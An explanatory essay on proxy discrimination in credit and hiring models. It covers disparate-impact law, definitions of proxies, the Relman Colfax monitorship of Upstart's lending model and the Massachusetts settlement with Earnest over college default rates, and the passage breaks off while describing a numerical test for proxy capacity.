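# Latent sensitive attributes in hiring and lending: unlisted features that drive disparities, and how they are found

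## What counts as a latent sensitive attribute

A latent sensitive attribute is a feature of a person that no law designates as sensitive but that still drives disparities in decisions about people. Anti-discrimination statutes mostly list protected attributes, such as race, sex and age, and forbid employers and lenders to base decisions on them. The college a person attended, the make of their phone and the way they write are not listed, so an employer or a bank may generally use them. But a rule based on one of these features can reject one group far more often than another.

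In the 1950s and 1960s, loan officers judged applicants one by one, and some lenders had written policies that openly disfavoured a group. A single woman, for example, might need a male co-signer to get a mortgage (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, 2022). A statistical model of past loans instead has weights on dozens or hundreds of features, which people may not have chosen with any group in mind. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), which shaped much of the later legal debate, Barocas and Selbst argued that data mining, the automated search for patterns in large sets of records, can discriminate without anyone intending it. One reason is that the features that help predict who will be a good employee or borrower may also reveal who belongs to a protected group. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries such information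 and can stand in for the protected attribute in a decision.

### The protected lists

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on employment discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Later federal statutes added age (for workers 40 and over), disability and genetic information. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. It also protects people who receive income from public assistance or have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. In the European Union, the equality directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation in employment. For goods and services, which include loans, they cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin, though many member states protect more attributes.

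Whether a feature is "unlisted" depends on who is using it and where. U.S. federal law protects marital status in lending but not in employment. It also bars health insurers and employers from using genetic information, while state rules for life insurers are inconsistent, as Prince and Schwarcz point out in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020).

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

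US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, including through a proxy chosen for that purpose. The standard example is redlining, in which lenders refused to serve neighbourhoods because Black people lived there. Disparate impact means harming a protected group more than others through a neutral rule that lacks sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm.

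Kumar and colleagues describe three steps in a disparate impact case over credit. First, the plaintiff shows that a specific policy disproportionately harmed a protected group. The defendant may then argue that the policy serves a legitimate business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendant refused a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or rule that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity. In 2022, the general consensus was that this doctrine applied to lending as well as employment, although the Supreme Court had never ruled on the point. The federal credit rules have since changed, in 2026.

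The usual measure of the harm is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval or selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. Under the four-fifths guideline, which US employment agencies issued in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. The guideline is a rule of thumb and does not determine whether anyone broke the law. Sample size also matters, because a ratio of 0.75 at a firm that hired four people shows very little and one of 0.85 across a hundred thousand applicants may well need explaining. Lenders compute the ratio too, but Kumar and colleagues note that higher courts generally expect a comparison of *qualified* applicants in credit cases, since information about creditworthiness is usually available.

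EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, much as US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, but it draws the line in a different place. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) explain that disparate treatment in the US requires either intent or an explicit classification by the protected trait, whereas direct discrimination in the EU does not require intent. Direct discrimination can also rest on a criterion inseparable from the trait, as pregnancy is from sex, and a defendant can almost never justify it. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice barred insurers from pricing by gender even though gender helps predict claims.

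### Two meanings of "latent"

Writers on fairness use "latent" in two senses. In statistics, a latent variable is one that nobody observed, so some papers call race "latent" when a data set has no race column. Race is then a protected attribute that was not recorded, and an analyst has to estimate it. The second sense covers features such as the college an applicant attended, which is not on the list of protected attributes. Anyone can read it in the application, and only its effect on groups is hidden. The term "latent sensitive attribute" is best kept for features of this second kind.

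Protected attributes often go unrecorded in US lending because Regulation B, which implements the credit act, forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. For mortgages, however, another statute requires lenders to collect and report race and gender. Lenders may also ask in order to test themselves, if applicants can decline, but Kumar and colleagues describe this as very uncommon. One suggested reason is that lenders fear the data would support claims against them. In 2003 the Federal Reserve considered lifting the ban and making some collection mandatory, but decided against it. The two kinds of latency compound each other, because a lender that does not know its applicants' race cannot easily notice that a college list is correlated with it.

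### A college list in two worlds

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. Eighty people in each group attended a college on list H. The lender rejects those 160 applicants and approves everyone else. It approves 720 applicants in group A (90%) and 120 in group B (60%). The adverse impact ratio is 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold, even though the lender never looked at group membership.

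How to interpret this depends on whether college alone matters for actual defaults (world one) or group alone does (world two).

| Default rate | World one | World two |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, college on H | 10% | 5% |
| Group A, everyone else | 5% | 5% |
| Group B, college on H | 10% | 10% |
| Group B, everyone else | 5% | 10% |
| All H graduates | 10% | 7.5% |
| All other applicants | 5% | 5.7% |

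The last two rows show why the two worlds are hard to tell apart. In world two, H predicts nothing within either group, but H graduates still default more often overall because half of them belong to group B, compared with one in seven of the other applicants. A lender that records college and repayment but not group would find H useful for predicting default in both worlds. Restricting the comparison to qualified applicants, those who would have repaid, does not help much either, because the ratio is 0.68 in world one and 0.67 in world two.

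### Three ways an unlisted feature produces a gap

In world two, the college list stands in for a protected trait. Using H helps the lender only because H partly indicates group membership. Weerts and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance. Women tend to drive more safely than men, and part-time work is more common among women. A model without a direct measure of careful driving might therefore treat part-time work as a sign of lower risk, even though working part-time doesn't make anyone a safer driver.

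In world one, the feature predicts the outcome within every group but is unevenly spread between groups. Within each group, H graduates default at twice the rate of others, but they are four times as common in group B. A hiring example from Weerts and colleagues follows the same pattern. If more education widens a person's vocabulary and tends to weaken religious belief, an algorithm that rates application letters by vocabulary, as a sign of qualifications, will mark down religious applicants. The algorithm is responding to education, and would do so among believers and non-believers alike.

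One feature can stand in for one trait while only correlating with another. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, genetic variants that predict certain cancers. Membership would stand in for genes, since people join because cancer runs in the family. Black customers would pay more on average, but membership would probably not stand in for race, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that already included each customer's race.

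Other features mark a group that isn't listed in any law. If H instead drew from both groups in proportion to their size, with 80 people from A and 20 from B, the lender would approve 90% of each group and the adverse impact ratio would be exactly 1. The lender would still reject all 100 H graduates, including any who would have repaid, and comparing A with B would not reveal this. Whether such people deserve protection is disputed, but their approval rate would be 0%, compared with 100% for everyone else.

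Real features can be hard to assign to a single mechanism. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) built a credit-scoring model and then removed its variables one at a time. For most variables and most groups, the average score changed by a point or less on a scale of zero to 100. The exception was the average age of the accounts on a person's credit report. Without it, among people with clean records, average scores rose by 5.4 points for those under 30 and by 6.7 points for recent immigrants. For credit, age and national origin are listed attributes, but recent immigration is not. A short credit history also gives a lender less evidence about the borrower, so all three mechanisms may be involved in this one variable.

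### Why deleting the protected field does not remove the gap

The obvious remedy is to leave the protected attribute out of the data, which computer scientists call blindness, or fairness through unawareness. We can see what this does and doesn't achieve by comparing, in each of the two worlds, a model that is given each applicant's group with one that is not. In every case, the lender rejects anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 6%.

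In world one, where college matters, the models with and without the group field make the same predictions. Both assign 10% to H graduates and 5% to everyone else, so both reject all H graduates, and the ratio is 0.67.

In world two, where only group matters, the model with the group field predicts default rates of 5% for group A and 10% for group B, and it rejects everyone in group B, which is plain disparate treatment. Deleting the field raises group B's approval rate from zero to 60%, but it also leads the model to use the college list, H, which had no weight when group was included. H is now the best available proxy for group, so the lender starts to reject H graduates, including 80 people in group A who default no more often than the rest of their group.

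Prince and Schwarcz think this substitution is nearly inevitable whenever a forbidden trait predicts the outcome and no permitted feature captures the reason more directly. Removing well-known proxies as well, such as postcode, only leads the model to less familiar ones. The problem is worse when features are combined. In work that Kumar and colleagues cite, the legal scholar Talia Gillis trained a model to predict race from the ordinary variables in mortgage data and found that together they predicted race better than zip code did. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls this "redundant encodings", meaning that other fields encode a protected trait several times over, so removing one copy leaves the rest. He offers no cut-off, and there is no obvious level of correlation at which a feature becomes worrying, or of relevance that would excuse a high correlation.

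In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone argues that firms also face a legal paradox, because they must ignore the protected attribute to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact. Barocas and Selbst trace this conflict to two theories of what the law is for. The anticlassification theory holds that the law should prevent firms from sorting people by group, so a lender that doesn't consider the protected attribute has done nothing wrong. Under the antisubordination theory, the law should prevent disadvantaged groups from being kept down, which makes the 60% approval rate itself the problem, however the lender arrived at it.

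### What makes a feature a proxy

If deleting the sensitive attribute fails because of proxies, it matters which features count as proxies, and researchers disagree about this more than their confident use of the word suggests. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, reviewed earlier definitions and found that they are based variously on association, causal effect and intention.

Association is the loosest criterion. A feature's proxy capacity is the extent to which someone could reconstruct the protected attribute from it. Learning that an applicant attended a college on H raises the chance that they belong to group B from 20% to 50%, and the correlation between H and group is about 0.33. These figures don't depend on repayment, so H has the same proxy capacity in both worlds. Relying on association alone is a problem because almost everything correlates a little with race or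 sex, and the size of the correlation depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is uncorrelated with the trait worldwide, strongly correlated in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. In another of his examples, a test for the sickle-cell gene variant correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not using it as a proxy for race.

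Some accounts add a causal effect on the decision. In symbols, with $F=1$ for an applicant whose college is on H and $F=0$ for one whose college is not, the condition is

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{do}(F=1)) \neq P(\text{reject} \mid \text{do}(F=0)),$$

where "do" means setting the feature by hand, as in an experiment, instead of picking out people who happen to have it. The college list passes easily, in both worlds: change an applicant's college from one on H to one that isn't, and a rejection becomes an approval. This rules out features that could reveal group but that the model ignores. It cannot separate a lender that profits from the link to group from one that doesn't.

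A definition can also require that the trait cause the feature for the feature to count as a proxy. H then qualifies if belonging to group B affects where people go to college, but not if some third factor explains both. Tschantz doubts that this requirement fits ordinary usage. An employer that wants workers with low healthcare costs might favour people willing to gather shopping carts. That willingness is a reasonable proxy for low costs because good health leads to both, although neither causes the other.

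Intent is also a separate matter, and default rates don't show it. A lender that adopted H to keep group B out has committed disparate treatment in either world, but one that adopted H after finding it in its repayment data has not, at least under US law.

The definitions that do distinguish the two worlds depend on why the feature is useful. For Prince and Schwarcz, proxy discrimination requires that a practice be useful at least in part because of its link to the protected group. A closely related definition, often attributed to the US Federal Reserve, comes from its work on credit scores. *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) addresses variables that predict only by standing in for group membership and have no predictive power within a group. The test is to re-estimate the model with group held constant. In world one, H graduates' default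 rate is 5 percentage points higher than others' both before and after this adjustment, so H is not a proxy. In world two, the difference falls from 1.8 points to zero, so H is a proxy.

| Definition | World one: college matters | World two: group matters |
|---|---|---|
| Association with group | Proxy | Proxy |
| Association plus an effect on the decision | Proxy | Proxy |
| Intention to reach the group | Depends on the lender's reason | Depends on the lender's reason |
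| Useful partly through the link to group | Not a proxy | Proxy |
| Predicts only through the link to group | Not a proxy | Proxy |

The last two rows give different answers in mixed cases, which are probably the most common kind. Suppose group B's default rate is 5 points higher than group A's, and within each group, H graduates' default rate is 1 point higher than other people's. The overall difference between H graduates and everyone else is then 2.8 points, but it falls to 1 point when group is held constant, so most of H's usefulness comes from its link to group. H is a proxy if the definition requires its usefulness to come "partly" from that link, but not if it says "only". Kumar and colleagues quote the Federal Reserve's definition, which uses the stricter wording, "solely".

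Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, objects to this whole approach. Sharma works at Upstart, an online lending company, and wants a way to vet features before they go into any model. Under the Federal Reserve's definition, a feature's status depends on the outcome being predicted, so checking it requires data on that outcome. H could be a proxy when the lender predicts default but not when it predicts early repayment. The complaint is fair from someone who has to screen thousands of inputs, and it leads towards numerical tests that measure only a feature's capacity to act as a proxy. But the definition gives the sensible answer about the sickle-cell test because it depends on the outcome. A screen based on capacity would flag H in both world one and world two, and someone would still have to find out which world the lender was in.

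The check also needs data on group membership, which lenders mostly lack. It works cleanly for linear models, where a feature's weight measures its importance, but Kumar and colleagues point out that complex models have no agreed measure of how much one variable contributes. Results can mislead even for simple models. If two features predict equally well, ridge regression (a method that penalises large weights) splits the weight between them, and Tschantz shows that each can then look like a proxy for the other.

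Weerts and colleagues distinguish a simple proxy, which is a single feature, from a complex proxy, which is a set of features that identify the group together. Their example is a boys' school that began to admit girls in a certain year. Once enough women have graduated, attendance alone is a weak predictor of sex, but former students above a certain age are all men. A reviewer who checked school and age separately could therefore approve both features.

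In EU law, a proxy of this kind may amount to direct discrimination because only men can meet the condition, which makes its link to sex "inextricable". UK courts, whose case law developed alongside the EU's, have required that everyone a criterion disadvantages belong to the protected group. The college list fails that test in both worlds because half the people it excludes are in group A. A claimant from group B would have to argue indirect discrimination, and the lender could try to justify the rule.

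Lenders have had to settle on their own working definitions. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people across the field for *The Fair Lending Model* and found that the details of how firms test for discrimination vary widely. Sharma, drawing on those interviews, reports that reviewers commonly combine judgement with improvised statistics, and that some institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. Credit scores differ clearly between demographic groups, but the industry has agreed to treat them as acceptable.

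## College attended: Upstart and Earnest

In the 2010s some US online lenders began to judge loan applicants partly by their education. Upstart launched a lending platform in 2014. Its model uses where applicants studied, as well as their credit history, to estimate their risk, price the loan and accept or reject the application. Banks and investors fund the loans. Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans, scored applicants partly by how often borrowers from their college defaulted. Some colleges have mostly Black or mostly Hispanic students, so the invented college list in the previous section has real counterparts.

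Upstart's case is unusually well documented. In December 2020, after an advocacy group accused it of penalising graduates of minority colleges, the company agreed to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax test its model. The first of the firm's four reports, all titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, came out in 2021. Working with outside statisticians, the firm published the others in November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024.

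### Price quotes for three graduates

The accusation came in *Educational Redlining* (2020), by the Student Borrower Protection Center, a non-profit that campaigns on student debt. Its staff used the rate-quote tool on Upstart's website, posing as a 24-year-old New Yorker with a bachelor's degree who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student loans. They kept income, job and savings the same and changed only the college, which makes this a paired application test. Over a five-year loan, a graduate of Howard University would have paid $3,499 more than a graduate of New York University (NYU), and a graduate of New Mexico State University $1,724 more. In its press release, *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges* (2020), the centre noted that Howard's students are 89% Black and New Mexico State's nearly 59% Latino, while fewer than 20% of NYU's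 are Black or Latino.

Three colleges are a very small sample. The centre had collected 26 quotes over two and a half months, all tied to one real person's credit report. According to Relman Colfax, Upstart replied that the credit report and the model had both changed in that time, and that these changes explained about half of the price differences. Upstart also said that the Howard graduate got a better rate than roughly half of the 26 invented applicants. The centre denies that the credit score changed in any relevant way during the period, and Relman Colfax took no side.

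Even by Upstart's account, half of the difference remained, so the quotes are good evidence that college affected the price. They are much weaker evidence of a racial pattern, because Howard ranked around the middle. The quotes alone can't establish whether the higher prices matched a real difference in repayment, or how real applicants fared as a group. Answering those questions required access to the model and its data.

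### From test scores to graduates' incomes

Soon after the study, Democratic senators wrote to Upstart, and the company explained how its model used the college an applicant attended. Upstart had sorted about 2,700 schools into eight tiers, mainly by the average SAT or ACT scores of incoming students, and the model used the tier rather than the individual college. More than 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half of the ranking. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, joined the centre in arguing that sorting schools by test scores carried the racial gap in those scores into lending.

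Before the monitoring began, Upstart dropped the test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted those incomes for about 400 "minority-serving institutions," its term for schools where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. The adjustment compares each school with the average for its group. Suppose graduates earn $40,000 on average across minority-serving schools and $50,000 across the rest. A minority-serving school whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a school in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000.

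Howard qualifies for this adjustment. New Mexico State, at 59%, does not, although federal law sets the threshold for a Hispanic-serving college at 25%. Upstart said the federal thresholds would have covered too many schools, including many University of California campuses. The monitor tested only the revised model and did not measure the effect of the changes, so its reports don't show whether the old tiers had widened racial gaps.

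### Looking for close proxies

The monitor used a two-step test to look for "close proxies", variables whose predictive value comes solely "or largely" from their link to a protected attribute. This definition is slightly looser than the Federal Reserve's. A lender that uses a close proxy risks a claim of disparate treatment.

In the first, the monitor trained simple models to predict each applicant's group from all of Upstart's inputs together. It scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of a group's members and mislabels fewer other people as members. It compared their scores with those from random guessing in proportion to each group's size.

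| Protected attribute | F1 from guessing | Best F1 from Upstart's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

The monitor also ranked the variables individually by a statistic called information value and flagged any above 0.3. Every variable was below 0.1 for race and national origin, and none exceeded 0.3 for sex. Several exceeded 0.3 for age, including the year of an applicant's latest degree.

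In the second step, the monitor retrained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on borrowers 62 and over, with and without the flagged variables. As in the college-list example, a pure proxy for age should not improve prediction within a single age group. The variables still improved prediction by a small but statistically significant amount in at least one of the two models, so Relman Colfax concluded that they were not solely proxies for age. Upstart already capped such variables, so a longer history made no difference beyond a certain point. It later accepted advice to lower the caps on the less traditional ones.

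The monitor found no close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age, but its tests had limits. The monitor judged the rise from 0.649 to 0.748 for sex to be insubstantial without having set a cut-off in advance. The race labels were estimated from surnames and addresses, and errors in them would make race look harder to predict. Upstart's model also combines its inputs internally, and the monitor could not inspect those combinations. It did try a random forest, a type of model that can combine variables in a similar way, and this predicted race no better than the simpler method (0.480). That result is somewhat reassuring, but Relman Colfax said it could not rule proxies out.

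### Approval and price gaps

A model with no close proxies can still have a disparate impact, so the monitor measured outcomes separately. It took applicants from the first quarter of 2021 who met at least one partner bank's minimum criteria, gave them all the same loan amount and term, and ran them through the model under one large partner's limits.

For approvals it used the adverse impact ratio, with a threshold of 0.90 in place of the usual four-fifths. The reasoning was that an automated model is easier to alter and retest than a hiring process, so it makes sense to look for alternatives sooner. For prices, meaning annual interest rates including fees, it used the standardised mean difference:

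$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{average rate for the group} - \text{average rate for the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of rates across all applicants}}$$

A value above 0.30 counted as a meaningful disparity. If rates had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, a group could pay 1.7 points more on average and stay under the threshold.

The ratio of Black applicants' approval rate to that of non-Hispanic white applicants was below 0.90. The ratio for women was between 0.90 and 1, while Hispanic, Asian and older applicants were approved at higher rates than their comparison groups. The ratio for Black applicants was again below 0.90 in the third quarter of 2021 and in Upstart's own figures for the first quarter of 2022, when Hispanic applicants also had a shortfall, though a smaller one. The public reports don't give the exact ratios, so a ratio described as below 0.90 could be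 0.89 or 0.70.

Black, Hispanic and female applicants all fared somewhat worse on price, but none of the differences reached 0.30. The parties' joint statement, *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), reported no pricing disparities, which slightly overstates the result. Upstart's system also rejects anyone whose calculated rate exceeds the bank's maximum, so a lower maximum tends to produce larger approval gaps and smaller price gaps. The partner in this test had the highest maximum on the platform, so approval gaps may well have been wider at other banks.

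Courts in credit cases usually expect comparisons to control for creditworthiness, but none of this analysis did. The monitor argued that such controls would hide what it was looking for, because adjusting for a credit score that itself causes a gap assumes that no better score exists. Upstart's head of public policy, Nat Hoopes, separately objected in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* that the ratio depends on who applies. A lender that attracts many applicants whom banks would usually turn away can approve more Black borrowers than its rivals and still have a worse ratio. That is a fair point about comparing lenders, but it doesn't address whether a given lender could use a model with a smaller gap for its own applicants.

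### The search for a less discriminatory model

Under the monitor's method, a ratio below 0.90 was a reason to look for a less discriminatory alternative, not a violation. A computer search tried many subsets of Upstart's variables. For each promising subset, the monitor adjusted the training settings, retrained the model and measured its error and approval ratios.

Several rules limited which alternative models the monitor would recommend. An alternative could not push another group's ratio below 0.90, significantly worsen an existing gap, or become much less accurate for one group. Small losses for other groups were acceptable. In the monitor's hypothetical example, a model that raises Black applicants' ratio from 0.68 to 0.88 could pass even if women's ratio falls from 0.99 to 0.98.

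Most candidate models lost too much accuracy or did not narrow the gap. Two were worth examining further, and both improved the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants. The table gives the changes relative to Upstart's own model.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

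Model 4 brought every group to 0.90 or above. The error points are on a confidential scale that reflects both default and early repayment, since a loan repaid early earns less interest. Model 2 was practically as good as the original at predicting default alone. Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so it would have gained directly from either model, while its funders would have borne the expected loss.

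The profit figures are based on the assumption that Upstart's existing model is exactly right about every borrower, but the model predicted too many defaults on a set of older loans. The data also cover only people who got loans, so no one knows how rejected applicants would have repaid.

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had replaced the underlying model before the analysis was finished. The firm recommended that Upstart apply the method to later versions instead. The public report does not list the variables that Model 2 dropped. College, the feature that started the dispute, was by then one of more than a thousand inputs, and none of the reports states how much of the approval gap came from it.

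### How much accuracy an alternative may lose

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. The two sides never agreed on how accurate an alternative has to be.

To measure a model's error, Upstart splits its past loans into parts, trains the model on all but one part, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until it has tested on every part. The results vary from part to part. From five such tests, the monitor calculated that the average error had a standard error of 10 points, meaning that a new set of tests would land within 10 points of the average about 68% of the time. The monitor proposed accepting any alternative model within that range, reasoning that Upstart already accepts that much uncertainty whenever it deploys a model. Model 2 fell within the range, but Model 4 did not.

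Upstart tests the old and new models on the same parts and measures the difference between them on each one. For example, if one model's errors on three tests are 100, 130 and 90, and an alternative's are 105, 135 and 95, the alternative is 5 points worse on every test. Without the paired comparison, that difference would look small next to the 40 points by which each model's error varies across the tests.

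Upstart seems to have the better case on the narrow statistical question. The monitor's range mostly reflects how hard each set of loans is to predict, which affects both models alike. The range also shrinks as the number of tests grows. With the 15 or more tests that Upstart runs, the monitor estimated a range closer to 5 points, which Model 2 only just meets. If the tests were independent, 25 of them would narrow the range to about 4.5 points and Model 2 would fail, even though neither the model nor the business had changed. The monitor replied that repeated tests reuse the same loans, so the smaller ranges are probably too narrow.

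The monitor's stronger argument is that a consistent difference can still be too small to matter. To check this, the monitor trained a baseline and a less discriminatory model on loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of the five parts. This was one experiment with a simplified model, and the monitor had used later data to choose which variables to drop, so the result is weak evidence on its own. But it is consistent with a familiar problem in lending, where conditions change and small advantages on old data may not last. Stephen Hayes, who led the firm's team, told American Banker that lenders who treat half a percentage point on such a metric as the difference between profit and loss are "probably kidding" themselves.

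Upstart answered that a bank may tolerate some loss of accuracy, but a company that sells predictions can't because investors would take their money elsewhere. Hoopes also recalled the subprime mortgage crisis, when lenders stopped caring whether borrowers could repay. Upstart typically updates its model for a gain of as little as 1 point, so by its own practice 4.8 points is not trivial.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, worried most about a rule that an alternative model must match the original's performance exactly. Developers tune a lender's existing model to do as well as possible on the chosen metric, so almost any alternative will score a little worse. Relman Colfax warned that under such a rule lenders will rarely if ever adopt an alternative, and elaborate testing becomes "window-dressing". Some lenders already accept a drop of up to 5% in a standard accuracy measure.

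The law at the time did not settle the matter. The official commentary on Regulation B referred to means that could "reasonably" serve the business need just as well, while some courts required an "equally effective" alternative. The monitor knew of no case that directly addressed the question and conceded that a judge might side with Upstart. The company later developed its own technique, which trains a second model to detect group disparities and uses that model's feedback to reduce them. It planned to use this technique only when a ratio fell below 0.80, and to rely on older methods between 0.80 and 0.90. Upstart says the results are substantial, but the monitor did not verify them.

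### Earnest and the Cohort Default Rate

Earnest's college variable, the Cohort Default Rate, was simpler and much easier to recognise. The US Department of Education publishes this figure, which is the average rate of loan default associated with each college. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement made in place of a lawsuit, Earnest used it to assess people who wanted to refinance student loans. Staff chose the variables and weights in Earnest's scorecard model by hand, hypothesising that these would predict default. Each applicant got a sub-score for their college's rate, and a higher total score brought a better interest rate. Earnest removed the variable on 13 September 2017.

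The office alleges that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be denied loans or given worse terms because of this sub-score. It gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. It also alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and had no firm procedure for checking whether the chosen variables predicted repayment.

Regulators had warned about this variable for years before Earnest launched its refinancing product in 2015. Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, criticised the variable in 2007, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did so in 2012. In 2014 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, found that the student lender Sallie Mae's use of it violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and barred the company from using it.

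A later model may have prolonged the effect. Earnest began making new student loans in 2019, and the office alleges that Earnest designed the model for these loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Those decisions were based on the scorecard, but until 2018 staff could overrule it. An underwriter might, for example, give a discount to someone who worked at a top law firm.

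A model trained on repayment data can learn that a feature doesn't matter, because the people who would have been penalised for it repay their loans. But a model trained to reproduce past approvals counts as accurate when it repeats the penalty. Deleting the college default rate would not fix this, because school rank or another stand-in could take its place.

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, test its models every year, and stop using both the Cohort Default Rate and school rank. It denies the allegations and any violation of state or federal law, and the agreement is not an admission. The office announced the settlement in July 2025 (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025), almost eight years after the variable was removed from the scorecard.

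### Refusal notices

That delay arose partly because applicants see a price or a refusal, not the variables behind it. The one legal exception is that a US lender must give specific reasons when it turns someone down. If a notice listed the default rate of the applicant's college, the applicant would learn that this feature had counted against them, and a regulator or lawyer who collected many such notices could see whom it affected.

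According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest could not reliably state the real reasons for rejecting an application. Employees who rejected an application manually chose one to three reasons from a fixed menu in the company's database. The models' education variables included the Cohort Default Rate, school rank and type of degree, but various versions of the menu did not cover them all. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. When it sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, the case went to an employee who had no insight into why the lending model had rejected the applicant.

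A false reason does more harm than a vague one. An applicant who was refused because of their college but told that they owe too much might spend a year paying down debt and be refused again. The false reason would also mislead anyone who later searched the notices for signs that education affected decisions. The settlement requires Earnest to use interpretable models and to have a way to check the accuracy of every reason in its notices.

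Accurate notices would still reveal only part of the problem. Each notice explains a single decision, so it can't show that using a college's default rate disadvantages Black applicants more than others, which requires comparing groups. Notices also work best when a few features dominate. When a model uses well over a thousand variables, as Upstart's does, college might shift many decisions slightly without being a principal reason for any of them.

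### A college's average and a person's own record

Cuomo compared the use of college default rates to mortgage redlining, because lenders were judging students by their "school neighborhood". The objection is that a college's default rate describes other people. But lenders use averages of some kind whenever they predict, so it helps to know when this one improves the prediction.

Suppose two colleges each have 1,000 graduates with loans. People with clean credit records default 5% of the time and people with missed payments 30% of the time, whichever college they attended. College X has 800 graduates with clean records and 200 with missed payments, so its default rate is 10%. College Y has 960 with clean records and 40 with missed payments, so its rate is 6%. A lender that can see each applicant's credit record learns nothing more from the college averages. If it uses them, it will charge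 a graduate of X with a clean record more than a similar graduate of Y, though both have a 5% risk of default.

If an applicant has no credit record at all, the best estimate is 10% for a graduate of X and 6% for a graduate of Y, so the college average is useful. Upstart makes this case for education data, arguing that people with short credit histories, such as the young and recent immigrants, can't get credit because they have never had it. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported results from Upstart's own tests, in which its model approved 27% more applicants than a more traditional model, at interest rates 16% lower on average. The bureau did not replicate these results, which describe the whole model and not the college variable alone.

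Real colleges are more complicated than X and Y. Where someone studied may predict future earnings, which a past credit record can't capture, so a college's average repayment record could add information even about people with long credit histories. That average may also reflect things that have little to do with the applicant, such as how much other students' families could help them in a bad year. Borrowers can improve their own records by paying on time, but they can't control the records of everyone else who went to their college.

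A lender could give the college average less weight as a person's own history grows. The settlement document describes no such adjustment in Earnest's scorecard, only a separate sub-score for the college. Banning the variable, as Massachusetts did, protects graduates of X with clean records, but it also changes the estimates for people with no record. If equal numbers of them come from each college, the lender will now estimate 8% for all of them, which helps those from X and hurts those from Y.

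## A test for inputs that reveal group membership

When Relman Colfax tried to predict applicants' sex from Upstart's inputs, there was no agreed standard for how accurate a prediction had to be to raise concern. In November 2026 Sharma, who works for Upstart, proposed a numerical test of a single input's proxy capacity, meaning how much the input reveals about a protected attribute. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on parts of the method, but Sharma does not disclose whether the company uses it.

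### Finding the most revealing region

The test checks one feature against one group at a time. An analyst divides the feature's values into regions and calculates the group's share of the people in each region. If the highest share reaches a threshold, T, the feature counts as a proxy. Each category of a feature such as occupation can be a region, and for a numeric feature such as income, the analyst can sort people into equal-sized bins.

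Smaller regions catch smaller pockets of a group but raise more false alarms, because the highest of many noisy shares tends to be too high. At one extreme, a single region containing everybody would have the same share of members as the whole population, so the test would never flag anything. At the other, if each person had their own region, the highest share would always be 100%. To limit false alarms, Sharma recommends comparing T with a lower confidence bound on the share.

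In the college-list example, the regions are H graduates and everyone else. Group B's share is highest among H graduates, at 50%.

### A threshold that depends on the size of the group

Whether 50% is a lot depends on how common the group is. Sharma measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more common a region is among members of the group than among other people. This ratio is the Bayes factor, $B$ (unrelated to group B). In the example, 40% of group B and 10% of group A attended a college on H, so the Bayes factor is 4.

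By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in the region belongs to the group equal $B$ times the odds for applicants in general. If π is the group's share of all applicants and $B$ is the strength of evidence that the lender requires, the threshold is

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}.$$

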